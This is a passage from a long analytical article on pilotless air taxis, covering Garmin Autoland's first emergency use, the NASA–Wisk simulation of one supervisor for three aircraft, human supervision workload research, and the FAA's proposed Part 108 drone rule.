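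The FAA first certified Garmin Autoland in May 2020, and the system is now in more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models (Walsh 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). The FAA approved it for the Epic E1000 AX in September 2026, and passengers on that aircraft can start it from several places in the cabin (Godlewski 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*).

Garmin Autoland had been used in only one recorded emergency by mid-October 2026, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Autoland landed it at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

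Two pilots and no passengers were aboard the aircraft, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The company that operated the aircraft said that neither pilot was incapacitated. They put on their oxygen masks, decided to let the system continue as a precaution, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Early reports, such as Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology*, wrongly said that the pilot was incapacitated minutes into the flight. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* notes that the system's automatic messages had also reported pilot incapacitation.

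This account comes from the operator, and the FAA had opened an investigation. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that the aircraft went on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, which is consistent with the operator's account because an aircraft can fly at that altitude without cabin pressure.

The landing is good evidence that the automation works in a real emergency, though one success can't show how often it would fail. No passengers were aboard and two pilots were watching, so the landing provides no evidence about how passengers would manage. Nobody without flying skills has yet used the button in an emergency. The automatic voice message about the pilots was false, and controllers had to act on it. On a pilotless aircraft, an attendant with a radio could correct such a message if the supervisor had lost contact.

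An air taxi that flies itself can already land without help, so the attendant would need the button only to order a landing, mainly when the link is lost and the supervisor cannot. A trained attendant is less likely than a frightened passenger to press it needlessly. The aircraft could announce its landing to controllers by radio, as Autoland does.

The Autoland precedent does not establish who would be responsible for the result. A passenger presses the button on a King Air because the pilot, who has final authority, can no longer exercise it. On a pilotless aircraft with a lost link, the pilot in command is healthy on the ground and may disagree with the decision to land.

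### The price of one seat in four

Removing the pilot is supposed to free weight and save a salary. An attendant adds back the weight and some of the salary, while the company still pays people on the ground. An illustrative example starts with the imagined passenger in DLR's magazine article, who pays 60 euros for a flight of about 10 kilometers in a four-seat air taxi. The attendant in the example costs 30 euros an hour and makes two flights an hour.

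| | Four passengers | Three passengers and an attendant |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | €240 | €180 |
| Attendant's pay | None | €15 |
| Left for all other costs | €240 | €165 |

On a full flight, the company loses a quarter of its fare revenue and, after paying the attendant, has 31 percent less for everything else. To make up for this, it would have to charge each of the three passengers 85 euros instead of 60.

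The loss is smaller if flights are often partly empty. Suppose that out of 100 flights, 40 have four customers, 30 have three, 20 have two and 10 have one. Fares then average 180 euros a flight without an attendant. With an attendant, only the full flights lose a customer, so fares average 156 euros, or 141 after the attendant's pay. That is still 22 percent less than without an attendant.

Whether customers would pay 85 euros is doubtful. In earlier research by Janotta and Hogreve, participants who took a virtual flight were willing to pay 47 euros on average, though for a different imagined trip. Some travelers already pay far more for helicopter seats between Manhattan and Kennedy Airport. In *Can Urban Air Mobility become reality?*, Pak, Asmer and colleagues (2023) cite prices from 195 dollars per seat, against 70 to 75 dollars for a taxi that takes up to four people. They consider such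 prices one reason the helicopter service has remained a niche.

The cost of carrying an attendant depends heavily on the size of the vehicle. A six-seat aircraft would lose a sixth of its fares on a full flight if an attendant took one seat, and the two-seat EH216-S would lose half. A three-car train on the Docklands Light Railway holds about 800 people, so one attendant's pay adds very little to each fare and the attendant takes no seat from a passenger. This is probably the main reason the railway can afford to keep staff aboard trains that mostly run themselves.

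If regulators required attendants on small air taxis, a company might well prefer to carry a pilot instead. The pilot would cost more to train and pay, but could take over from the automation, and the company would need fewer people on the ground. An attendant makes more sense for a limited period, as eight of the German participants suggested, or on particular flights. A company could offer one to a passenger who needs help leaving the aircraft, and would then lose a seat only on those trips. The attendant would also have to get back, which could take up a seat on the return flight.

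## The NASA and Wisk simulation: one supervisor for three aircraft

An attendant takes up a seat on every flight, but one supervisor on the ground can watch several aircraft. The supervision ratio compares the number of supervisors with the number of aircraft they watch at one time, so 1:3 means one supervisor for three aircraft. On July 15, 2026, Wisk announced that it had tested a 1:3 ratio with NASA in a simulator. The test is the closest thing so far to public evidence for the plan that Boeing and Wisk published in 2023.

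### What Wisk and NASA simulated

According to Wisk (2026), NASA and Wisk connected Wisk's Autonomy Lab in Mountain View, California, with Future Flight Central, an air traffic control simulator at NASA's nearby Ames Research Center. The two-story simulator gives controllers a 360-degree view of a simulated airport. The simulated aircraft followed predetermined instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport. Brinkmann, a journalist who interviewed Wisk's lead program manager for operations, Annie Cheng, puts the distance at about 65 kilometers, which takes just under 18 minutes to fly at 120 knots.

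NASA provided the air traffic controllers, who talked to Wisk's supervisors while the simulated air taxis shared the airspace with conventional traffic. The controllers used their existing tools and procedures. Cheng told Brinkmann that one aim was to show that remotely supervised flights are "doable without major changes in air traffic control". If the controllers had needed new equipment, Wisk would have had to wait for the FAA to buy it.

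The four-day simulation covered normal flights as well as emergencies that Wisk and NASA had designed together. In one kind of emergency, an aircraft broke off its approach and landed at an alternate site. In some runs, one supervisor faced more than one emergency at a time, which is a much harder test of the one-to-three ratio than three uneventful flights.

### What the researchers measured

Wisk lists five measures. The first, communication response time, is presumably how long a supervisor takes to answer a controller. Wisk does not define the second, task latency, but it probably means how long a supervisor takes to complete a task after it comes up. The aircraft flies two nautical miles during each minute of either delay.

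The third measure is situation awareness, which has three levels in its standard definition. A supervisor has to perceive the relevant facts (such as an aircraft's altitude), understand what they mean for the flight, and predict what will happen next. Researchers often measure it by freezing a simulation without warning, hiding the display and asking questions. Wisk does not say whether it used this method.

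The other two are workload scales that the supervisors fill in themselves. On NASA's Task Load Index, a person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. On the Bedford Workload Scale, which British researchers developed with test pilots, a person rates how much spare capacity they had for other tasks. The ratings run from 1, for an insignificant workload, to 10, for a task the person had to abandon.

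Both scales are easy to administer and widely used, but they measure only how busy people felt. A supervisor who never noticed that an aircraft was running late would probably report a low workload. So the workload scores mean little without the situation awareness results.

### Which numbers are public

Wisk has published the ratio, the route and a list of what it measured, but no results for any of the five measures. AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* and AVweb's coverage contain no results either. Wisk and its program manager have described the scenarios only in general terms. Wisk declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it simulated at a time or per day. Cheng said only that it was "more than one flight in the air at a time", so it isn't clear how much of the four days each supervisor spent with three aircraft.

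NASA does not appear to have published its own report on the simulation. Its Pathfinding for Airspace with Autonomous Vehicles Subproject, which worked on bringing remote cargo aircraft and air taxis into ordinary airspace, had ended by February 2026. In an overview of that research quoted by AVweb, NASA is more cautious than Wisk, writing that "in the future, one pilot could potentially manage multiple aircraft remotely".

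The claim became stronger as it spread. In the body of its release, Wisk writes that the work "evaluated whether" one supervisor can manage three aircraft, but the line under the headline says the milestone "substantiates the feasibility" of the ratio. Aerospace Testing International then described a simulation "showing that" one supervisor can do it, and Brinkmann's article described the supervisor as doing it "safely". These articles all rely on the same announcement and interviews with the same company, so they are not independent confirmation.

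The most important missing information is how the same supervisors performed with one aircraft. If they answered controllers in four seconds with one aircraft and five with three, the ratio looks good, but if their response time rose from five seconds to fifteen, it does not. It would also help to know how many supervisors took part and what Wisk had decided in advance would count as failure. The supervisors came from Wisk, so they probably knew the system better than a newly hired supervisor would.

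A simulation of this size can show whether the procedures work and where the supervisor gets overloaded, but it can't measure rare errors, so even excellent results couldn't show that the ratio is safe by airline standards. If the three aircraft flew for eight hours on each of the four days, with ten minutes on the ground between flights, they would make about 200 flights. Even if the supervisor made no dangerous mistakes in any of them, the upper limit on the rate of such mistakes would be about 1.5 percent per flight, or one in 67 flights, at 95 percent confidence.

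### Where the number three comes from

Boeing and Wisk proposed the 1:3 ratio before there was evidence to support it. AIN (2022) reported in September that the first version of their plan had "multi-vehicle operators" managing up to three simultaneous flights. Shortly afterwards, Gary Gysin, then Wisk's chief executive, told Popular Science (*Wisk’s next-gen air taxi aims to transport four passengers with no pilot*) that the goal was for one person to monitor ten aircraft. A spokesperson added that this was for the future and that the first ratio might be more like one to three. The 2023 plan kept three as the limit for the first years without a pilot aboard.

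The main reason to have each supervisor manage more aircraft is cost. According to Corona, Wisk's head of system and operations integration, proving that one supervisor can manage several flights is "paramount" to making air taxis affordable. The table illustrates this with invented but plausible figures, in which a supervisor costs the company $100 an hour and each aircraft makes two flights an hour with three passengers aboard.

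| Supervision ratio | Supervisor's cost per flight | Supervisor's cost per passenger |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | $50.00 | $16.67 |
| 1:3 | $16.67 | $5.56 |
| 1:10 | $5.00 | $1.67 |

Having one supervisor oversee three aircraft instead of one saves about $33 per flight. Going from three to ten saves another $12 but adds seven aircraft to the supervisor's screen. On these figures, the economic case for going to three is much stronger than the case for going from three to ten.

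### How many aircraft one person can attend to

The usual estimate comes from research on robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from how long a robot can work before it needs a person again, which they call neglect time. The other quantity is the time the person must spend on the robot each time, or interaction time. The number of robots one person can handle is the fan-out:

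fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

If each air taxi needs two minutes of the supervisor's attention and can then be left alone for eight, the fan-out is (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5. While the supervisor deals with one aircraft, the other four fly by themselves, and each needs attention just as its turn comes.

Olsen and Wood use a closely related equation in *Fan-out* and explain how to measure its terms. The fan-out rises when better automation lets an aircraft be left alone for longer or a better display shortens each interaction.

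In practice, aircraft do not take turns so neatly. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise uncrewed aircraft, and her colleagues therefore added waiting time to the formula. An aircraft may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because the supervisor has not yet noticed that it needs anything. In simplified form:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

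If each aircraft in the example waits two minutes on average, the fan-out falls from 5 to 3 (8 ÷ (2 + 2) + 1). I chose these figures for illustration, so the match with Wisk's ratio is not evidence for that ratio. Real values would have to come from measurements like the response times and task delays that Wisk and NASA recorded in July.

Another way to look at the limit is the share of time the supervisor is busy. In the example, each aircraft takes two minutes in every ten, or 20 percent of the supervisor's time. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, cite earlier experiments in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The participants were directing missiles, so the threshold may be different for air taxis.

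| Situation | Share of the supervisor's time |
|---|---|
| Three aircraft on normal flights | 60% |
| Four aircraft on normal flights | 80% |
| Three aircraft, one with an emergency that takes 80% by itself | 120% |
| The aircraft with the emergency, after colleagues have taken the other two | 80% |

One emergency would raise the supervisor's workload from comfortable to impossible. The supervisor would have 12 minutes of work to do in ten minutes, so some of it would go undone. Often this would be harmless, because the other two aircraft can finish their flights alone. But a controller who asks one of them to turn expects an answer within seconds, and a vertiport may need a decision about a landing slot.

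The formulas also treat each aircraft as a separate problem. Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly assume independent tasks in their study of people controlling several robots. But air taxis on the same network share vertiports and weather. If a vertiport closes, all three aircraft heading there need a new destination at once. If each takes two minutes to redirect, the supervisor would not start on the third for four minutes, during which it would fly eight nautical miles. An average fan-out of three, calculated from ordinary days, does not account for these simultaneous demands.

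A supervisor with three aircraft on 20-minute flights receives a new mission intent every ten minutes on average. With ten aircraft, one would arrive every three minutes, and the supervisor would have to do all the work on a flight in that time. Software could take over some of this work, but the supervisor's job would then differ from the one in the 2023 plan.

### What experiments have found

NASA has studied this question for years under the name "m:N", where m people look after N aircraft. In the earlier studies that Chancey and Politowicz list, one person handled two to eight uncrewed aircraft or up to 12 missiles. The delivery company Zipline has used one person for 24 small aircraft. Chancey and Politowicz's answer to how many vehicles a person can handle is "it depends", mostly on how much the vehicles do by themselves.

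The two researchers designed an experiment with Wisk's plan in mind. They wanted 30 participants with experience as drone operators or pilots. Each would act as a supervisor and watch ten-minute recordings of either two or four eVTOLs, one fewer or one more than the three in Wisk's plan. A memory task would interrupt them rarely or often, for short or long periods. They would have to remember where a shape had appeared three steps earlier, which is hard enough to stop them thinking about the aircraft. At three points the researchers would stop the recording and ask, for example, for each aircraft's altitude and heading and which sector it would enter next.

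Chancey and Politowicz expected longer and more frequent interruptions to make the answers worse, and four aircraft to be harder than two. They had tested eight people when they presented the design in October 2024, and the presentation contains no results. The participants only watch and cannot give orders or talk to controllers, a limitation the July simulation did not have. But the design isolates the important question of how quickly a supervisor loses track of the other aircraft while dealing with something else.

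Politowicz also co-authored the study that has received the most attention, by NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology. Aerospace America reported on it in January 2026. The team first flew five drones at once, with one person for each. Then they simulated one person watching several aircraft and asked participants what they thought of the displays. They also showed participants static mock-ups with ten vehicles.

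The participants said that watching ten aircraft would "significantly diminish attention", and the researchers concluded that going from four to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface. Participants consistently reported that they could not monitor several vehicles at once, and they expected to leave the routine work to the automation and turn to one aircraft when it had a problem.

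Virginia Stouffer, an aviation consultant who attended the presentation, concluded that more than four aircraft would be problematic. Brinkmann repeated this in July as background to Wisk's announcement. The published quotations support a narrower conclusion. The researchers compared four aircraft with ten, which leaves open whether five or six would work, and the evidence against ten is what people said about a still picture. The comparison also does not show that four is safe. Politowicz himself warned that the number depends on what the person has to do and may not carry over from small drones to air taxis.

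A study with Wing, a drone delivery company, suggests that the number of aircraft may affect supervisors' workload less than one would expect. Julie Adams of Oregon State University presented the results at NASA in July 2025, according to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025). Wing's pilots in command supervised drones from 10 to 24 launch sites, which Wing calls nests. Their workload stayed low to moderate and did not change much with the number of nests or drones, but it rose when they needed to communicate.

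When the pilots had to avoid two other aircraft at once, their measured workload was the lowest of any condition, but their situation awareness got worse. Workload scores are therefore misleading by themselves. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes simulations of a different kind of work, in which pilots managed four aircraft even in complex situations. Those pilots also did worse when they had to avoid other traffic, especially when there were two intruding aircraft.

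Neither result transfers directly to Wisk, whose aircraft would avoid other traffic by themselves. The finding about communication probably transfers better. A delivery drone's operator rarely needs to talk to a controller, while an air taxi under instrument rules needs someone to answer every call. Three aircraft might be in contact with three different controllers, and their supervisor can speak to only one at a time. Wisk hopes the July data will help replace some spoken communication with digital messages, which might do more to increase the number of aircraft each supervisor can handle than any improvement to the aircraft.

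NASA's working group has drawn a similar conclusion about the limits of a single ratio. Samantha Emerson, a scientist at Aptima, the company that runs the group's meetings, says the right ratio also depends on the density of other traffic, the size of the area and the person's role (Aptima, 2026). A subgroup is developing computer models of when people need to intervene, so that a company could run a scenario thousands of times before applying to the FAA. Such models could cover rare events that four days of simulation with real people cannot, provided that the modeled supervisor makes mistakes as often as a real one.

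### Long watches in which nothing happens

Too little work is also a problem. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, after wartime radar operators had missed submarines late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. During the two-hour test, they missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Many later experiments have found the same decline, although it tends to be smaller in people doing varied work than in people watching a dial.

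Chancey and Politowicz likewise say that supervisors' situation awareness can fall under a high workload because attention is divided, and under a low one because of boredom and complacency. The number of aircraft per supervisor therefore has a lower limit as well as an upper one. In the example above, a supervisor with one aircraft would be busy only 20 percent of the time, while one with three would have enough to do to stay alert. The Wing results are consistent with this, since the pilots' situation awareness improved slightly when there were more drones.

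However, adding aircraft only helps if they give the supervisor more to do. If the automation improves until each aircraft needs attention once a flight, supervising ten could be as dull as supervising one, and an emergency would come as a greater surprise. Shorter shifts, rotation between jobs and practice emergencies would all help. Wisk's *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* (2025) describes tests that use questionnaires and record eye movements and heart rate, which could detect when a supervisor has stopped paying attention. It does not report any results or how long the sessions lasted. A session of an hour or two would miss much of how attention changes over a working day.

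### Handing over the other aircraft

Under Boeing and Wisk's approach, a supervisor facing an emergency keeps the aircraft in trouble and hands the other two to colleagues. This makes sense because the supervisor already knows what has gone wrong. But it adds two transfers when the supervisor is busiest. If each takes a minute, the aircraft in trouble flies four nautical miles while its supervisor is talking about the other flights.

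The alternative is to hand over the aircraft in trouble, as in Langley's plan for its own drone flights, which Politowicz presented in 2025. A supervisor passes the "unhealthy" aircraft to someone who can concentrate on it, taking into account whether the problem can be solved quickly or needs sustained attention. There is only one transfer, and the other flights continue undisturbed. But the new supervisor has to learn about an emergency that is already under way, and may need to ask about things the first supervisor already knew.

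If an air taxi has an emergency, whether its supervisor should keep it or hand it off probably depends on how fast the emergency is developing. A passenger with chest pains needs a supervisor who can act immediately, so the first supervisor should keep that aircraft. A slow battery fault leaves time to brief another supervisor. A fixed rule would be easier to teach but wrong in some cases.

Either way, someone must have room for more aircraft. If every supervisor already has three, two colleagues who each take one more will have four each, which is more than the 2023 plan allows. The company could keep one supervisor free. In a center with ten supervisors and 30 aircraft, this would raise the staff from ten to eleven and the supervisors' cost per flight in the earlier example from $16.67 to about $18.33. A company that starts with three aircraft would need two supervisors instead of one,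 which doubles their cost per flight. The economics of 1:3 therefore depend on a large fleet, but the first service will almost certainly be small.

Outside emergencies, supervisors may also transfer aircraft at takeoff or landing, or when the airspace becomes crowded, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026). One of the working group's subgroups is collecting best practices for these handovers. In *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff asked experts to work through scenarios with large uncrewed cargo aircraft. Such discussions are good for finding steps missing from a procedure, but they can't show how often people will skip a step when they are in a hurry.

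### The Predator B crash of 2006

On April 25, 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona, because of a skipped step. It was a Predator B, a large uncrewed aircraft, which a pilot flew from a ground station. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, found that the trouble began when the pilot moved control from one console to another in the same room.

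The station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one that normally controlled the camera. Each had a lever whose function depended on what the console was doing. On the console that flew the aircraft, the forward position kept the fuel valve open and the middle position closed it. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually stood in the middle.

During the flight, the pilot's console froze, and he switched control to the camera console. He did not use the checklist, which required matching the levers first. The camera console's lever was in the middle, so the switch cut off the fuel and the engine stopped.

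The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He deliberately shut down the ground station's connection to trigger the aircraft's lost-link procedure, in which it was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a stored route until somebody regained contact. Without engine power it could not climb, and it glided into the ground.

In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB cited the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor who should have been in the station with him. It also criticized the system's maintenance. The consoles had frozen nine times in the three months before the crash, twice on the day of the flight, and nobody had found out why.

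A Wisk supervisor could not repeat this exact mistake, since the supervisor has no fuel lever and the aircraft is meant to reject unsafe commands. But a supervisor's workstation also has settings that a colleague's may not share. If a controller tells an aircraft to hold and its supervisor hands it over before entering the instruction, the new supervisor would see an aircraft on its normal route and have no reason to change anything. A transfer should therefore include what the first supervisor has promised to controllers, as well as what the aircraft is doing. The system could also block the transfer until both workstations match and the new supervisor has confirmed it.

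The pilot in Arizona moved between the consoles himself, so he did not have to explain anything to a colleague. In a handover between two supervisors, settings may be mismatched, and one person may also fail to tell the other something important. The lost-link procedure, which failed in Arizona, was designed for a healthy aircraft with a broken connection, but the pilot used it on an aircraft with a different fault. The Wisk aircraft is supposed to handle a second failure after losing its link, and a simulation could test this together with a handover. Wisk's description of the July scenarios mentions neither.

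## Drone rules and the supervisor without a pilot certificate

No American rule yet sets out what training Wisk's supervisors need. The closest thing to one is the FAA's proposed drone rule, Part 108, which would let companies fly drones beyond anyone's sight with staff who need no pilot certificate. The proposal shows how the FAA might divide a pilot's duties among people who are not pilots, though it would not cover aircraft with people aboard.

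### Where Part 108 stands

The FAA published its proposed Part 108 rule on August 7, 2025, and had not finalized it by December 3, 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major federal rules, had been reviewing the final version since July 10. Congress gave the FAA 16 months after the proposal to finalize the rule, so the deadline is December 7. The FAA missed its deadline for the proposal by about eleven months.

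The final rule may therefore differ from the proposal described here. Agencies normally respond to public comments in the text published with a final rule, so that text should include the FAA's replies to its critics.

### One certificated pilot for one drone

Part 107, the current rule, covers drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) that normally stay within sight of the person flying them. eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* requires every flight to have a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for the drone and has final authority over it. The rule for the pilot in command of a crewed aircraft uses almost the same wording.

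A remote pilot certificate is much easier to get than an ordinary pilot certificate. Applicants must be at least 16 and pass a written test and a security check, but they do not have to show they can fly. Someone without the certificate may handle the controls only if the remote pilot in command supervises directly and can take over immediately.

Part 107 also bars anyone from flying, commanding or observing more than one drone at the same time. The FAA can waive this limit and the requirement to keep the drone in sight. But waivers suit individuals better than companies. DRONELIFE (2025) explains that even a waiver for company-wide flights had to be in the name of one person, who then carried the responsibility and liability. Pilot Institute, a training school for drone pilots, gives the example of a pipeline company that has to manage 20 separate waivers to keep its inspections going.

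### The operations supervisor and the flight coordinator

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight") summarizes the two posts that would replace the remote pilot in command under Part 108. The operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall safety and security of the company's flights, including making sure that they follow the rules and the limits of the aircraft, and that all staff have the training and knowledge they need. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary to keep them safe. Neither post would require any FAA pilot certificate.

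The titles are easy to confuse with Wisk's. The flight coordinator, who watches aircraft in the air, is most like Wisk's supervisor. The operations supervisor is more like the director of operations at a charter company, who sets procedures and hires and trains people but does not take part in each flight.

The proposal nevertheless gives the operations supervisor the legal position of a pilot in command. According to Pilot Institute, the supervisor would be "directly responsible" for the safety and security of all the company's drones and "the final authority" over them. Under Part 108, that person might be at home asleep while a hundred drones are flying, whereas Part 107 uses the same words for someone who is watching one drone and can decide what it does next.

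If a delivery drone's battery starts to fail at night near a village, the flight coordinator on duty sees the warning and can intervene, but does not have final authority. The operations supervisor does, but may not know until morning. In practice the company would have to delegate the decision in advance, through its manual. Final authority would then mean writing good instructions for the coordinator, and an investigator would ask whether the instructions were adequate and whether the coordinator followed them.

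Investigators could at least find out who was involved, because the company would have to record the names of the staff assigned to each flight. Such records would also help with EHang's flights in China, where the data sheet does not put either of the two people at the control station in charge.

A flight coordinator would have limited means of intervening. Pilot Institute describes a requirement for "simplified user interaction", under which the drone keeps itself stable in normal and abnormal conditions and a person has much less to do. The drone's design would rule out most of what a remote pilot does with a stick, as Wisk's design does.

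### Five hours instead of a certificate

Flight coordinators would need at least five hours of experience with the make and model of drone, under a qualified coordinator or the operations supervisor. To stay current, they would need five hours every 12 months. An operations supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise, and the company would decide whether the person was qualified. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which co-wrote the proposal, would check people in both roles for security risks, in some cases with fingerprints and a criminal records search.

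Five hours is 15 flights of 20 minutes, while a charter pilot who carries passengers under instrument rules generally needs at least 1,200 hours. The comparison is partly misleading, because pilots spend many of their early hours learning to control an aircraft by hand, which a coordinator would never do. But pilots also learn in those hours to recognize worsening weather, talk to controllers, and turn back when a customer wants to go on. A coordinator would learn little of that in five uneventful hours with a drone.

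The proposal looks stronger when compared with Part 107. A new remote pilot may never have flown a drone before the first paid job, whereas a coordinator must have practiced on the actual model. But the FAA sets the remote pilot's written test, while a coordinator's trainers would work for the company that needs the coordinator on shift.

The FAA would require only a permit for the simplest flights, such as small deliveries away from dense crowds, but an operating certificate for heavier drones, larger fleets or more crowded areas. Companies with a certificate would need a training program and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and reducing risks.

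Under the limits Pilot Institute lists, staff could also work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten consecutive hours of rest in every 24 and a day off each week. A coordinator could work three 14-hour days and one eight-hour day. Federal rules generally limit air traffic controllers in towers to ten consecutive hours. Since people watching a screen can start to miss signals within half an hour, the 14-hour limit seems hard to defend for coordinators, though it may suit staff who load packages.

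### How many drones one person may watch

The proposal doesn't set a single limit on how many drones one flight coordinator can handle. Manufacturers would have to state a limit in their manuals, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones at once case by case.

Permits would also cap the size of a company's fleet, which is a different limit.

| Type of permit | Most drones in the fleet |
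|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 |
| Demonstrations | 50 |
| Aerial surveys | 25 |
| Civic interest, such as disaster response | 25 |
| Agriculture | 10 |
| Training | 10 |
| Recreation | 1 |

Zipline has reached 24 drones per coordinator. If a company's manual allowed that ratio, the company would need five coordinators to have 100 drones in the air. A company with an operating certificate could often fly a larger fleet.

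It makes sense for the manufacturer to propose the ratio, because it knows how often the drone needs help. But a high ratio would also help it sell drones, and it cannot know how busy the airspace will be where its customers fly or how often their staff will need to speak to somebody. Speaking to people raised the workload of Wing's pilots more than extra drones did. The FAA's review would have to cover both local conditions. An air taxi company could use the same arrangement, with a ratio from Wisk as the maximum and a lower one from the FAA for difficult routes.

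### Why the FAA wants the company to answer

The FAA's main reason is automation. In a passage of the proposal quoted by DroneXL (2025), the agency argues that the pilot's role has shrunk and will keep shrinking as drones become more automated. It adds that the industry relies on technology partly because a drone has no responsible person aboard to keep the flight safe.

The second point, that nobody is aboard, is weaker than the first, because drones under Part 107 also carry no people and the FAA still requires a certificated pilot for each of them. The difference is that drones are now more automated and fly farther from the person supervising them, who has to rely on the drone's equipment anyway once it is out of sight.

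Another argument is that responsibility should go to whoever controls the risks. The company buys and maintains the drones, trains the staff and decides how many aircraft each person watches. AVweb's *Part 108’s Implications for Drone and GA Safety* describes the change as making organizations, and not just individual pilots, liable for training, equipment and safe flying. This would reduce the unfairness of blaming a Wisk supervisor for a failure that nobody on the ground could prevent. A coordinator watching 20 drones after five hours of training should not take the blame for the company's staffing and training decisions.

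But a certificate also protects its holder. A pilot who refuses to fly in bad weather can point out that the FAA might suspend their certificate if they went. Flight coordinators would have no certificate to lose, so they would have one less argument against a manager pressing them to launch. The company might lose its permit after an accident, but that is a distant threat to someone deciding whether to launch one more flight.

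### What the comments were about

Huber (2025), in *Part 108*, an article for a helicopter association's magazine, counts nearly 3,100 public comments, but the official record in the Federal Register (2025) lists 1,025,014. The larger number may include many copies of the same letter, and the FAA would learn little more from them than from one copy.

Supporters mostly wanted an end to waivers. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry trade association AUVSI, criticizes the "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" for holding back larger services. In a comment published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Furchtgott-Roth favors general rules for the same reason. She adds that the drones would stay at or below 400 feet, while crewed aircraft generally have to keep at least 500 feet from people and buildings. Both arguments would apply equally if flight coordinators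 needed a pilot certificate.

Pilots' groups objected mainly to the risk of collisions. Daleo reports that pilots represented by the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest airline pilots' union, and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) feared that the proposal would endanger crewed aircraft. According to AOPA's *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule*, firefighters, crop-dusting pilots and balloonists, who all fly low, joined AOPA in asking for simpler right-of-way rules.

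Today a drone must give way to every crewed aircraft. Under Part 108, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to the drone, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas.

This is also an objection to removing the pilot, though not phrased as one. Under Part 107, a person on the ground watches the sky around the drone and can spot a balloon that broadcasts nothing. A flight coordinator miles away cannot, and drones would have to detect such aircraft themselves only over the most crowded areas. Elsewhere, only the balloonist, who can't steer, would be able to see the danger.

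Among people in the drone business, the argument was more directly about the two posts.

- DroneUp, a drone delivery company, wanted to rename the flight coordinator the "Remote Operational Control Specialist" and train coordinators as helicopter ambulance companies train their control specialists. Those specialists follow flights from the ground and help assess risks, and their initial training normally takes at least 80 hours.
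- Drone U's *Part 108*, a set of suggested comments from a training company, backed approval of companies instead of individual pilots, with credentials for each role. It also wanted pilots or supervisors to keep a manual override for when the automation is not working properly.
- A counter-proposal in DroneXL (2025) would keep most of Part 108 but add a separate path for low-risk flights beyond sight. A certificated remote pilot in command would fly these by hand or along simple programmed routes.

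DroneUp's suggestion is the most useful for air taxis. It would not require a pilot certificate, but it would set a much higher training standard, taken from an existing job in passenger aviation. The manual override is harder to justify. A coordinator with five hours of practice who cannot see the drone may well do worse than faulty automation, so an override would require more training.

Ryan reports that the FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026, but only on right of way and the devices that broadcast an aircraft's position. The FAA may have considered the two posts settled or had enough comments about them.

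### What an air taxi would need

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that Part 108 would not permit carrying people. Lifting this ban would not be enough to bring air taxis under the rule, because drones would also have to stay at or below 400 feet and weigh no more than 1,320 pounds (599 kilograms) with their load. Wisk plans to fly at 1,200 feet and above, and even the small EH216-S can weigh 620 kilograms with passengers.

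The FAA could instead copy the two posts into Part 135, the charter rules that Boeing and Wisk expect to use, but it would have to change or add several things.

1. **Final authority on each flight.** Part 135 requires a pilot in command for every flight. The operations supervisor has the authority but is not involved in each flight, and the flight coordinator is involved but lacks the authority. The simplest solution would be to give the coordinator final authority over the aircraft on his or her own screen.
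2. **Air traffic control.** A drone below 400 feet rarely needs a conversation with a controller. A coordinator for air taxis under instrument rules would have to understand clearances and answer within seconds.
3. **Passengers.** Neither post includes briefing passengers, watching them or deciding to divert for someone who is ill.
4. **Airworthiness.** Manufacturers of Part 108 drones would declare that they meet industry standards that the FAA has accepted. Air taxis go through the full certification that Wisk has applied for.
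5. **Training.** Five hours would have to become a program that includes emergencies, handovers and several aircraft at once.

Part 108 already becomes stricter as more people live under the route. The FAA could treat passengers as one more step up, but the existing steps are mainly designed to protect people on the ground. A failing drone can come down in an empty field and hurt nobody, but the same landing is dangerous with four people on board.

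### ICAO and Europe keep the remote pilot

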